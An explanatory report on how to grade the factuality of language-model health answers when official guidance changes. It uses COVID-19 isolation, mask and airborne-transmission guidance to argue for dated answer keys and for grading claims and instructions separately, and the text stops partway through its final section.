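# Judging the factuality of language model health answers when official guidance changes during an outbreak

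## How model health answers are graded, and why changing guidance breaks the grading

Researchers measure the factuality of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking it questions and comparing its replies with answers they consider correct. In medicine, those answers mostly come from physicians or from official guidance, meaning what a named health authority tells people to do or believe on a given date. The method assumes that the correct answers stay the same while the test is in use, but during an outbreak they often change. An authority may change its advice within weeks, whether because of new studies or for other reasons.

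Until late December 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised people who tested positive for COVID-19 but had no symptoms to isolate for ten days. On December 27 it cut the period to five days, followed by five days of wearing a mask around other people. "Ten days" was therefore the right answer to "I tested positive for COVID-19 but have no symptoms. How long should I isolate?" in mid-December and the wrong answer in mid-January. If a researcher had added this question to a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, in early December, anyone using that key a month later would still mark "ten days" correct and would mark down a model that gave the new guidance. A key written in January would wrongly fail a model that had answered "ten days" in December, before the change. In March 2024 the CDC dropped the fixed five-day period as well, so both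 keys are now out of date.

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 25 percent to work out what is causing symptoms. Nearly half of these users called the information extremely or very helpful. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that about one in ten ChatGPT conversations is mainly about health and medicine. It draws on 3.4 million conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026.

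### Reference answers, rubrics and model judges

The simplest way to grade a reply is to compare it with a reference answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built a benchmark of 4,326 short questions this way. Two people answered each question independently, and the team kept the question only if their answers agreed. A second model compares each reply with the reference answer. It grades the reply "correct" if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even tentatively, and "not attempted" otherwise. The team admitted only questions whose answers would never change, and they barred writers from adding "as of 2023" to a question because they thought it made the set contrived. This approach suits trivia, such as who won an award in 2010, but a test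 for outbreaks cannot exclude questions whose answers change, since those are the ones people most need answered.

Many benchmarks contain questions whose answers change over time. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified such questions in five popular non-medical benchmarks, released between 2017 and 2023, and looked up the current answers online. By July 2025 the answer key was out of date for between 24 and 64 percent of these questions, depending on the benchmark. One key from 2023 still gave China as the world's most populous country. The team also counted how often a model gave the current answer and was marked wrong. This happened on 17 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o-mini and on about 10 percent for several older or smaller models, so outdated keys do the most harm to the most up-to-date models. These figures are approximate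 because the lookup was automatic and human reviewers accepted about 90 percent of its results.

Few health replies can be judged on a single fact, so medical benchmarks tend to use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, often written by a physician, with points for what a good reply should contain and sometimes deductions for what it should not. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, uses rubrics of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the company has a network of more than 260 physicians, whose comments on sample replies become rubric criteria.

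A rubric's criteria reflect the guidance in force when they were written, which is easy to overlook. The design rules of *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, require criteria that follow current clinical guidelines and that a pre-med undergraduate could apply without expert judgment. This makes scoring consistent, but it also means that nobody is responsible for noticing during grading that a guideline has changed.

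Vaguer criteria would stay valid longer as guidance changes, but they catch fewer errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted a single clinical error into each of many model answers and had a model grade both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. The two versions most often tied. On HealthBench, the original won about 60 percent of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, while chance would give 50 percent. Question-specific criteria separated the two versions better than generic ones did, but only if they named the fact that the error had altered. Criteria that name such facts are also the ones that become outdated when guidance changes.

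The grader in these studies is usually itself a model, which receives the question, the reply and either a reference answer or a rubric, and returns a structured assessment. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) says researchers must first validate any such grader against physicians, and this caution seems warranted. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), no single base model agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another on all five clinical tasks. Three leading commercial models also disagreed with one another when scoring the same replies against the same rubric.

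Changing guidance also makes grading harder because the judge may rely on its own training data instead of the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and tested whether judges followed them. The judges tended to side with what they had learned in training. The failures almost disappeared when the replacement matched that training, so the judges could evidently follow the procedure. A researcher who corrects a key from "ten days" to "five days" may therefore find that some grades do not change. Similarly, Farrow and colleagues found that their grader often flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge and a model from the same family may share the same gap, which inflates the score. In an outbreak, both could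 settle on an answer that was correct under earlier guidance but no longer is.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A model without search answers from patterns it learned in training. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Developers publish these dates, but the data may thin out gradually rather than stop at one date. Anthropic lists February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge for its model Claude Haiku 4.5 and July 2025 as the end of its training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), which locates cutoffs with finance questions, also found February 2025. If guidance changed in spring 2025, the change would be somewhere in the training data, but the model's answers about it would be unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found a larger mismatch for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, putting its effective cutoff at September 2023, ten months before the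 date OpenAI declared. Beyond that point, the model declined only about a third of the questions and answered the rest.

Even when a change has reached the training data, a model may not mention it unless the question does. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on the changes. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 models named only the old place in 89 to 100 percent of replies about one class of abolished units. Most models that had learned of the reform would look outdated unless the question named it. One plausible reason is that far more text describes the old map. Years of pages repeating an old health recommendation could have the same effect, although this test covered place names rather than medical advice.

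Retrieval can get around the model's training cutoff. Software searches a collection of documents, or the web, and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,929 multiple-choice questions based on 687 UK government public health documents. The passages raised accuracy substantially, and some small models that had them matched or beat larger models that didn't.

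This test measures agreement with the documents. For free-text replies, one of the team's criteria forbids any claim that the supplied guidance does not contain, so a reply loses marks for adding a sound new finding that is not yet in the guidance. That rule is reasonable for a government's own chatbot, but it is a poor measure of truth when the guidance is out of date. Old passages can also make a model's answers less current. One of the benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues examined supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the replies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the old answer key. With the passages, they matched the old key more often, by 12 percentage points.

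### What moves when guidance changes

Evidence, official guidance and models can all change at different times. The evidence, meaning what the studies available on a given date support, changes when researchers report results. Guidance changes when an authority decides to act. The model changes when its developer retrains it or when retrieval finds a newer page. These changes follow no fixed order, so guidance may trail the evidence by months, run ahead of it, or diverge from it altogether. A model's answer may contradict current guidance because it is based on last year's advice, or because it is based on a study that the authority has yet to take up. A grader who uses only the guidance as the answer key will mark both answers wrong.

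It helps to grade factual claims and instructions separately, because a claim has to be checked against studies and an instruction against what the named authority advised on that date. When the CDC shortened isolation to five days, it argued that people pass on most infections in the day or two before symptoms begin and the two or three days after. Studies can support or undermine that claim. The instruction to isolate for five days rests on the claim and also on judgments about how much remaining risk to accept and how many workers a country can spare during a large wave. Rochelle Walensky, then the agency's director, said at the time that the decision also reflected what people would tolerate. Similarly, in early 2020, the claim that masks block droplets was compatible with the advice not to buy them, because that advice was partly about saving supplies for hospitals.

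The gap between official guidance and the evidence for it widens in an emergency. In ordinary times, a body such as the World Health Organization (WHO) may spend a year or more on a guideline. It frames the questions, commissions reviews of the relevant studies, rates how certain the findings are, and has a panel weigh benefits against harms and costs. In an outbreak, it does all this in weeks or days and relies on small early studies, experience with related diseases and expert judgment. It may act on limited evidence because people go on infecting one another while it waits, and a precaution with few downsides can be worth taking even if it only might work. GRADE, the rating system that the WHO uses, allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence when lives are at stake. The WHO can therefore recommend a measure while the evidence for it is weak, and a reply that gives only one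 of these facts may mislead without containing an error.

Changes in guidance also affect an answer key in different ways. In a guidance reversal, the authority withdraws or contradicts what it said before. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised keeping peanuts from children at high risk of allergy until age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008, and by 2017 US guidelines recommended giving peanut to high-risk infants from four to six months. Narrowing leaves the old answer right for some people. In May 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration restricted Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, until then open to all adults, to those who could not or would not take another one. To grade the reply "yes, you can have it" after that change, a grader needs to know whether the person asking is in that group.

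A change in the strength of a recommendation is harder to grade, because the old answer becomes too weak or too strong without becoming false. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force left mammograms for women in their forties to individual choice, and in 2024 it recommended one every two years. The correction of an error is different because the old answer was never true. In March 2022 the CDC removed about 72,000 deaths from its online COVID-19 tracker after finding a coding mistake. Anyone who quoted the higher figure in February had quoted the official page accurately. The cut in the isolation period from ten days to five does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because people were still told to isolate. For grading, it is like a reversal because no answer can match both numbers.

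An obvious fix is to date the answer key. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this for 1,913 claims from model answers in Japanese, tying each label to the date the evidence was retrieved. Each label is then well defined, but only for that date, and nobody can rerun the test for a month earlier or later. Only some of the six models that tried to check the claims responded to a stated reference time. An outbreak test needs several reference answers to the same question, each with the dates between which it held, the authority that gave it and the place where it applied.

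## Advice on public mask wearing, 2020 to 2021: writing reference answers with dates

Between February 2020 and July 2021, the CDC changed its advice three times on whether people should wear masks in shops, and the WHO changed its advice once. Archived pages and news reports show the day of each change, so masks are a good subject for an answer key with dates. The key below covers only the question "Should I wear a mask in a shop?" because advice for hospitals, private homes and outdoor spaces changed on different dates.

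### What each authority advised, and why

On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", as 10News (2020) reported, and that health workers who could not get them would be at risk. At the time, the CDC advised people with symptoms, health workers and those caring for the sick to wear masks. Adams's post linked to the CDC's guidelines, according to The Hill's *Surgeon general* (2020).

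On April 3, the CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* began advising people to wear cloth coverings in places such as grocery stores, where they could not easily stay six feet apart. The CDC explained that recent studies had shown that many infected people have no symptoms and that others pass on the virus before they feel ill. The page lists seven of these studies, all about who carries or spreads the virus. None tested masks, so the CDC cited no new evidence on how much cloth would help. Supply was still a concern, and the CDC asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators to health workers. A later version of the page cited laboratory and clinical studies showing that cloth reduces the spray from the wearer's nose and mouth.

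The WHO did not follow in April. It had issued *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020) on March 19 and revised it on April 6 as *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020). Neither version recommended masks for healthy people in public, although the April text listed points for governments to weigh if they wanted to go further. On June 5 the WHO advised governments to encourage mask wearing where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep apart. Xinhua's *WHO recommends wider use of face masks to curb COVID-19* (2020) reported that people aged 60 or over, or with underlying conditions, were to wear medical masks. The WHO's technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, explained in an interview carried by RNZ (2020) that the advice for everyone else meant a fabric mask. The WHO attributed the change to studies from the preceding weeks, but acknowledged in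 the new guidance that high-quality, direct evidence for masking healthy people was still missing. The two authorities had by then given healthy people opposite advice for nine weeks.

The next change came on May 13, 2021, when the CDC said in its *Interim Public Health Recommendations for Fully Vaccinated People* (2021) that people who were two weeks past their final vaccine dose could stop wearing masks in most places. It cited growing evidence that vaccinated people were less likely to catch the virus or pass it on. ASIS International's *Fully Vaccinated People Do Not Need to Wear Masks in Most Settings* reported that Walensky, the CDC's director, also pointed out that everyone over 12 could by then get a vaccine.

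That advice lasted until July 27, when the CDC recommended that vaccinated people wear masks in indoor public places wherever transmission was "substantial" or "high". The Delta variant was spreading, and average reported cases had risen from about 12,000 a day in late June to over 60,000, according to the CDC statement that HSToday (2021) reproduced. AIHA's *CDC Recommends Vaccinated People Wear Face Coverings Indoors* (2021) describes this as a reversal of the May guidance, but the May answer still held in counties with less transmission. Transmission counted as substantial above 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, or when more than 8 percent of tests were positive. A county could cross either threshold on any day, so the right answer there could change without a new CDC decision.

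### The record as an answer key

The table lists reference answers based on this history. Each row gives the start and end dates of the answer's validity interval, the period in which it holds for that authority and place.

| Question | Authority | Place | Population | Answer | Start date | End date | Source | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask in a shop? | CDC | US | Healthy people | No | By Feb 29, 2020 | Apr 2, 2020 | 10News | News reports only |
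| Mask in a shop? | CDC | US | General public | Yes, cloth | Apr 3, 2020 | May 12, 2021 | CDC | CDC archive, Apr 3, 2020 version |
| Mask in a shop? | WHO | Worldwide | Healthy people | No | By Mar 19, 2020 | Jun 4, 2020 | WHO, WHO | April text in a Pan American Health Organization repository, added Apr 8, 2020 |
| Mask in a shop? | WHO | Areas of widespread spread, where distancing is hard | General public | Yes, fabric; medical if 60 or over or at higher risk | Jun 5, 2020 | Nov 30, 2020 | Xinhua | Same repository, June text |
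| Mask in a shop? | CDC | US | Fully vaccinated | No, unless local rules require it | May 13, 2021 | Jul 26, 2021 | CDC | Copy made May 14, 2021 |
| Mask in a shop? | CDC | US | Not fully vaccinated | Yes | May 13, 2021 | Feb 24, 2022 | CDC | Copy made May 14, 2021 |
| Mask in a shop? | CDC | US counties with substantial or high transmission | Fully vaccinated | Yes | Jul 27, 2021 | Feb 24, 2022 | AIHA | CDC archive, Aug 19, 2021 version |
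| Mask in a shop? | CDC | Other US counties | Fully vaccinated | Optional | Jul 27, 2021 | Feb 24, 2022 | AIHA | CDC archive, Aug 19, 2021 version |

The WHO's June row ends because the WHO issued a new text, *Mask use in the context of COVID-19* (2020), on December 1. The answer for a crowded shop was still broadly yes, but the conditions had changed, so the new text needs its own row. The last CDC rows end because the agency replaced its transmission thresholds on February 25, 2022, with a measure that also counted hospital admissions.

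The narrow question also avoids an inconsistency in the CDC's May 2021 page. In its summary of changes, the CDC wrote that vaccinated people no longer needed a mask "in any setting" except where laws or local rules required one. Further down the page, it still advised them to wear one in prisons and homeless shelters. If the question covered all indoor places and the reference answer relied on the summary, a grader would mark a correct reply about shelters wrong.

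*Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues, 2022) split COVID-19 tweets into monthly sets because facts about the pandemic kept going out of date. It also tried windows that close when the day's tweets stop resembling those of the day before. Monthly sets are too coarse for guidance, however. The CDC changed its mask advice on April 3, 2020, so a single reference answer for that month would be wrong either for the first two days or for the other 28.

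### Why one date is not enough

The answer key needs the date when advice took effect and the date when someone published or recorded it, because a model cannot retrieve a page before it exists. The WHO dated its spring guidance April 6, but the Pan American Health Organization's repository logged it on April 8. A chatbot that searched only this repository on April 7 would have found older advice. As-of grading judges an answer by what was known on the question date (the date the user is assumed to be asking), so the chatbot should not lose marks for giving that advice. If answers are instead graded against what the user should ideally have heard that day, the key would use April 6.

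The two dates can differ even on one page. A CDC copy of its vaccination page from July 24, 2021 is marked "Updated July 21, 2021" but lists its changes as updates "as of July 16". If the answer key has only one date field, two careful people could enter different dates.

Dates that software adds are even less reliable. A federal content-sharing record for the CDC's April 2020 mask page, *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020), has an "updated" date of June 27, 2026. A retrieval system that ranked pages by that field would treat advice from 2020 as if it were from 2026. Catalogue entries can also mislead. The CDC's archive has an entry for *Interim public health recommendations for fully vaccinated people* (2021) labeled July 27, 2021, the day the agency asked vaccinated people in many counties to mask again. But the entry's description still repeats the May advice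 that they need not wear masks. Anyone who filled in the table from that description would record the old advice under the date of the new advice.

The key has a column for an archived copy of the guidance behind each row. The CDC's archive entry for the April 3, 2020 recommendation includes a checksum, a string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A later researcher can use the checksum to confirm that the text is the same as when the grader used it.

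### Grading one reply on three dates

Suppose a healthy adult in New York asks whether to wear a mask in a shop, and a model replies, "No, healthy people don't need one. Masks don't protect the public from the virus, and hospitals are short of them." The reply contains one instruction and two factual claims, and the table shows the grade for each part as of the date the question was asked.

| Part of the reply | Mar 25, 2020 | Apr 20, 2020 | Jun 20, 2020 |
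|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, by CDC guidance | Correct | Superseded | Superseded |
| Instruction, by WHO guidance | Correct | Correct | Superseded |
| Claim that masks don't protect the public | Too strong | Too strong | Too strong |
| Claim that hospitals are short of masks | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The reply would pass in March and fail in June if graded as a whole, but only its instruction went from pass to fail. The claim about protection was already too strong in March. Earlier trials, mostly on influenza, had found no clear benefit from masks in the community, but they had not shown that masks don't work. The supply claim stayed true, but after April 3 it no longer supported the instruction, because homemade cloth coverings don't reduce hospitals' supply of masks.

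The two authorities disagreed on April 20, and a single mark would not show that. If the user asks what the CDC advises, only the CDC row applies. If the user asks what to do in New York, it seems fairest to use the national authority's row and also to accept a reply that reports both positions and attributes each. The two disagreed again in June 2021, when the WHO urged vaccinated people to keep wearing masks while the CDC was telling those in the United States that they could stop.

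If a user of a live service asks a question without a date, the log usually records when they asked, and the grader can use that date. An undated benchmark question is harder to grade, because a model answering in 2026 will reasonably answer for 2026, and none of the rows above covers that year. The benchmark prompt therefore has to state the date, using the "as of" wording that Wei and colleagues kept out of their trivia set.

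Sometimes a text survives without its date. Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) explained that Adams's remarks from February and March 2020 went around again online in April and May, after Adams had changed position. If the sample reply has no date, a grader can list the periods in which its instruction would have been right, but can't give it a mark. Under CDC guidance, the two main periods ran until April 2, 2020, and, for vaccinated shoppers, from May 13 to July 26, 2021. A grader who knows only that the reply is old therefore can't tell whether it was wrong when written.

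### What the mask trials found

The claim about protection is hard to grade because researchers still disagree about it. In a WHO-commissioned review of observational studies, published in *The Lancet* on June 1, 2020, Derek Chu and colleagues found that people who wore masks had much lower odds of infection. But most of the studies took place in hospitals, many concerned the related diseases SARS and MERS, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the finding as low.

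The first randomized trial of masks against COVID-19 appeared that November. Henning Bundgaard and colleagues had assigned about 6,000 Danish adults to receive either surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or neither. After a month, 1.8 percent of the mask group and 2.1 percent of the others had been infected. The result was compatible with anything from a 46 percent reduction in infections to a 23 percent increase. Fewer than half of the mask group reported wearing masks exactly as advised. The trial measured only whether masks protected the wearer, whereas the CDC had argued for them in April mainly as a way to protect other people.

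Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested mask promotion in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Free masks and promotion raised mask wearing from 13 to 42 percent. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests were about 9 percent lower than in comparison villages, and about 11 percent lower where people received surgical masks. The result for cloth masks was too imprecise to show whether they helped. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalyzed the data and objected that staff, who knew which villages were getting masks, had enrolled more people there. The raw counts of confirmed cases differed by only 20, so much of the estimated benefit depends on whether the groups were comparable.

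In January 2023, Tom Jefferson and colleagues pooled trials like these with older ones on influenza in a review for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. They concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference. Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded to the wider coverage by calling "masks don't work" a misleading reading, because the trials tested whether promoting masks helps and many participants did not wear them. In a Norwegian trial published in 2024, 8.9 percent of people asked to wear surgical masks reported a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2 percent of those not asked to, but the participants knew which group they were in.

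Much of the dispute depends on which claim is being tested. Laboratory studies support the claim that a mask catches some of the droplets its wearer breathes out. The answer key should treat the claim that advising a population to wear masks reduces infections separately, and label it "contested" from November 2020, when trial results began to arrive. Before then, "untested in trials" would be more accurate. A reply that states flatly that such advice works, or that it doesn't, would lose the mark for the claim but could still earn the mark for the instruction. The "contested" label also needs a validity interval, because a large new trial could end the dispute.

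### When the judge is out of date

A judge model can still mark answers wrongly with a correct answer key if its own knowledge is older than the key. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives a plausible but hypothetical example in which a model that has not learned the latest WHO guidance on COVID-19 compares two replies and prefers the one based on the 2020 guidelines.

The nearest measurement comes from *Judging Against the Reference*, which replaced the reference answers given to the judges. On science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5 percent of replies correctly with the original references, 77.1 percent with plausible replacements, and 49.8 percent with random replacements of the same type, such as one person's name for another. The judges' most common error was rejecting replies that matched the reference they had been given. Stronger instructions to follow the reference helped GPT-4o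 somewhat. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent on the random replacements, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

An updated health answer is more like a plausible replacement than a random one, which suggests a smaller effect. The judges also resisted replacement answers less on fast-changing facts, perhaps because they had learned those facts less firmly. The effect for mask advice is hard to predict, because the advice changed quickly but the internet has many confident statements from every stage of it. The experiment used only deliberately wrong replacement answers, so it did not test how an old judge handles health guidance that has really changed.

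Judges can also rely too much on the key. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited one of 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They tested each citation once with a question date after the replacement and once with a date before it, when the citation was still right. The four main judges handled the earlier dates well. In a pilot, a different model had rejected almost every old citation regardless of date, and it would have looked excellent in a test without the earlier dates.

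The team then deleted half the replacements from the record it gave the judges, so that 24 outdated standards appeared to be in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations when it had only the texts of both standards, but only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. Warning the models that the record might be incomplete recovered most of the lost catches for both, but also led to some false alarms about standards that were still valid. An answer key on masks with a missing end date would have the same kind of gap, and a judge that trusted the key would keep passing the superseded answer. It therefore makes sense to test a judge before using it, by giving it the same reply dated before and after a known change and checking that the mark changes.

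### A key taken from official pages

The UK Health Security Agency has built a much larger answer key from its own guidance. For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), Harris, Grayson and colleagues collected 1,150 government documents, split them into sections and had a model write multiple-choice questions about the sections that contained recommendations. After automatic filtering, 8,090 questions remained. Experts reviewed 800 of them and estimated that about 5.5 percent of the whole set was ambiguous or invalid. GPT-4.5 answered 92.5 percent correctly, compared with 88 percent for non-specialists who could use a search engine. Without answer options, no model exceeded 75 percent.

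The benchmark deals with changing pages mainly by fixing a date. The multiple-choice prompt refers to guidance on the government website "as of 08/01/2025", which means January 8, though Americans would read it as August 1. The free-form prompt has no date. If a model answered it using a later revision, the judge would compare the answer with the January text, under instructions to reject any detail that the supplied passages don't contain. Feldman and colleagues changed the judge and its criteria in their follow-up, but factual consistency remained a weak point. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with two human reviewers was only 0.06 and 0.17, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.46.

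About 31 percent of the multiple-choice questions come from documents that the government revised at least partly in 2024, after the training data for many of the models ended. Harris and colleagues consider the high scores especially notable for that reason. But they caution that a document's latest revision may have been minor, and a model can answer correctly from an old copy if the relevant sentence never changed. To learn whether models keep up with changes in guidance, the team would need to know which answers changed and when.

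The team designed its pipeline to be rerun as guidance changes, which would keep the answer key current. It also removed questions based on documents with withdrawn guidance. That is sensible for testing current knowledge, but testing whether a model keeps using old advice after a change would require the superseded answers in those documents. Keeping those answers, with start and end dates, would let the same questions serve both tests.

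## Airborne spread of COVID-19, 2020 to 2024: telling lag from outrunning the evidence

Between March 2020 and May 2021, the WHO and the CDC rewrote their accounts of how people catch COVID-19 but kept most of their practical advice. This was nearly the reverse of what happened with masks, where the advice changed but the evidence about the masks themselves hardly did. The airborne case helps separate two errors that a grader using only an answer key would confuse. A model lags when it keeps giving the superseded answer after guidance has changed, and it outruns the evidence when it asserts something before the available studies support it.

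### How the official account changed

On March 28, 2020, the WHO posted a graphic on social media, *FACT CHECK* (2020), with the headline "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". The WHO's reason was that the droplets people produce when they cough, sneeze or speak are too heavy to hang in the air. A version for the press, *Coronavirus* (2020), labeled the claim that COVID-19 is airborne "INCORRECT" and asked readers to help stop misinformation. The WHO was responding to a rumor that scientists had confirmed airborne spread. According to the Philippine news site Rappler, one popular version of the rumor also claimed that the virus stays in the air for eight hours.

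The WHO gave its reasons a day later in *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). It defined airborne spread as infection by particles smaller than 5 micrometers, which can float for long periods and reach people more than a meter away. An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported any airborne spread. Some hospitals had looked for the virus's genetic material in the air around patients and found none. A laboratory study had detected the virus in floating particles for up to three hours, but the researchers had made those particles with a high-powered machine that doesn't simulate a cough. The WHO therefore accepted airborne spread only as a possibility during procedures such as inserting a breathing tube. It also acknowledged that the CDC and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. Donald Milton, who studies airborne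 germs at the University of Maryland, told NPR (2020) that the CDC "has it exactly right".

On July 6, Milton and the physicist Lidia Morawska published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, urging health authorities to recognize airborne spread. They cited measurements showing that people exhale particles small enough to float across a room, and an outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou, China, where video showed no contact between the families who fell ill. They conceded gaps in the evidence for airborne spread but argued that the evidence for spread by large droplets and surfaces had similar gaps, and that better ventilation was a sensible precaution in the meantime.

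Three days later, the WHO conceded in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) that short-range spread by aerosols (fine floating particles) "cannot be ruled out" in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. Benedetta Allegranzi, the WHO's technical lead for infection prevention, called the evidence "not definitive" (KPBS, 2020). Milton told NPR's Pien Huang (2020) that he was glad the WHO had "moved a little bit" but disappointed that it had not gone further.

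On Friday, September 18, the CDC's page on how COVID-19 spreads began to list aerosols among the most common routes. The agency removed the text on Monday, saying it had posted a draft in error, according to WHYY's *CDC publishes — then withdraws — guidance on aerosol spread of coronavirus*. Jay Butler, its deputy director for infectious diseases, told reporters that the draft had gone up "without any technical review" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Becker's Hospital Review's *COVID-19 guidance on airborne transmission was posted by mistake, CDC says* quotes a senior official who said the text "does not reflect our current state of knowledge". Butler's explanation concerns procedure and leaves open whether the draft was right, while the official rejected its content.

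The October 5 replacement was milder. In a statement, the CDC (2020) acknowledged reports of "limited, uncommon circumstances" in which people had caught the virus from someone more than six feet away or from someone who had just left the room. The CDC's *Scientific Brief* that month described "several well-documented examples", typically after an infected person had spent more than half an hour in an enclosed space, often singing, shouting or exercising.

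In 2021 the WHO and the CDC both went further. On April 30 the WHO explained on its website that aerosols can stay suspended or travel more than a meter, a passage quoted in RACGP's *‘A welcome step’: WHO acknowledges aerosol spread of COVID-19*. A week later, the CDC's *Scientific Brief* (2021) put inhalation first among three routes of infection and described infection beyond six feet as "repeatedly documented". By December 23 the WHO's public page, *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), used the word "airborne" for spread at short and long range.

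The WHO and four public health agencies, including the CDC, agreed on new terms in a *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024). "Airborne transmission" now covers inhaling infectious particles of any size at any distance. Several prominent scientists, including Kimberly Prather and Trisha Greenhalgh, rejected the new terms, according to Bloomberg News' *It's Taken 100 Scientists Two Years to Rename Airborne Viruses* (2024).

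### Why they read the same evidence differently

In July 2020, the WHO defended its position by pointing to gaps in the evidence. No study had found live virus in air samples, only genetic material, which can come from dead virus. Nobody knew how much virus a person had to inhale to become infected. In two reports, health workers exposed to patients had stayed uninfected while wearing ordinary medical masks, which should protect poorly against fine particles. Outbreaks at choir practices, restaurants and fitness classes suggested airborne spread, but people there had also been close together and touched the same things. The CDC added in October that if the virus spread mainly as measles does, it would have moved around the world faster in early 2020 and infected more people by then.

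These were reasonable grounds for doubt, but the WHO did not hold all routes to the same standard. In the same July brief, it noted that no report had directly demonstrated infection from contaminated surfaces, but still called that route "likely" because the virus survives on surfaces and related viruses spread that way. The indirect evidence for aerosols was comparable, yet the WHO said only that this route "cannot be ruled out". The letter's complaint about unequal standards therefore seems fair. The CDC later undercut the claim about surfaces, concluding in May 2021 that they did not contribute substantially to new infections.

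Infections at close range could come from either droplets or fine particles, because fine particles are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, as the CDC pointed out in 2021. Both authorities had taken these infections as a sign of droplets. Similarly, the measles comparison counts against efficient spread over long distances, but not against inhalation across a table.

One of the gaps in the WHO's evidence closed quickly. In August 2020, John Lednicky and colleagues posted a study reporting live virus in hospital air collected 2 to 4.8 meters from patients.

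The practical consequences of the word "airborne" also mattered. In hospitals, it can lead to requirements for respirators, special isolation rooms and limits on moving patients, and respirators were scarce in 2020. The 2024 terminology panel still warned that applying full airborne precautions wherever fine particles might carry a disease would have legal and financial consequences and put poorer countries at a disadvantage. But Greenhalgh and colleagues argue in *How Covid-19 spreads* that inaccurate early accounts of transmission shaped a flawed policy response "with tragic consequences".

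The practical difference for the public was smaller. The BMJ editorial *Covid-19 has redefined airborne transmission* notes that masks, distance and fewer people indoors help against every route, and that the main change is a greater need for ventilation. The CDC left its recommendations unchanged in October 2020 and again in May 2021. A model could therefore give an outdated explanation but current advice, which is another reason to grade claims and instructions separately.

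### Measuring a model against three dates

The difference between lag and outrunning the evidence can be expressed with three dates for one claim:

- *e* is the date on which the published evidence met a threshold that the graders fixed in advance.
- *c* is the date on which a named authority changed its guidance.
- *a* is the date on which the model's answers changed, which graders have to estimate by asking the same question repeatedly.

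Usually *e* comes before *c*. If *a* falls after *c*, the model lagged behind guidance by *a* − *c*. If *a* falls between *e* and *c*, the model was ahead of guidance but supported by evidence. If *a* falls before *e*, the model outran the evidence by *e* − *a*.

Sometimes an authority acts as a precaution, and *c* comes before *e*. A model that changes its answer between *c* and *e* then meets two of the definitions, because it has changed later than the guidance and earlier than the evidence. Its answer needs two grades, one for how it reports the guidance and one for how it presents the evidence. "The CDC now advises this" would be correct, although late if the model took months to catch up. Stating the same claim as an established fact would be too strong.

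The claim being tested has to be exact. "COVID-19 is airborne" is a poor test item because "airborne" had a narrow official meaning in 2020 and has a broad one now. "People can catch COVID-19 from someone across a poorly ventilated room" is better because it avoids the disputed word and describes something a study could observe.

For this claim the CDC's *c* is October 5, 2020. Two thresholds for *e* seem defensible:

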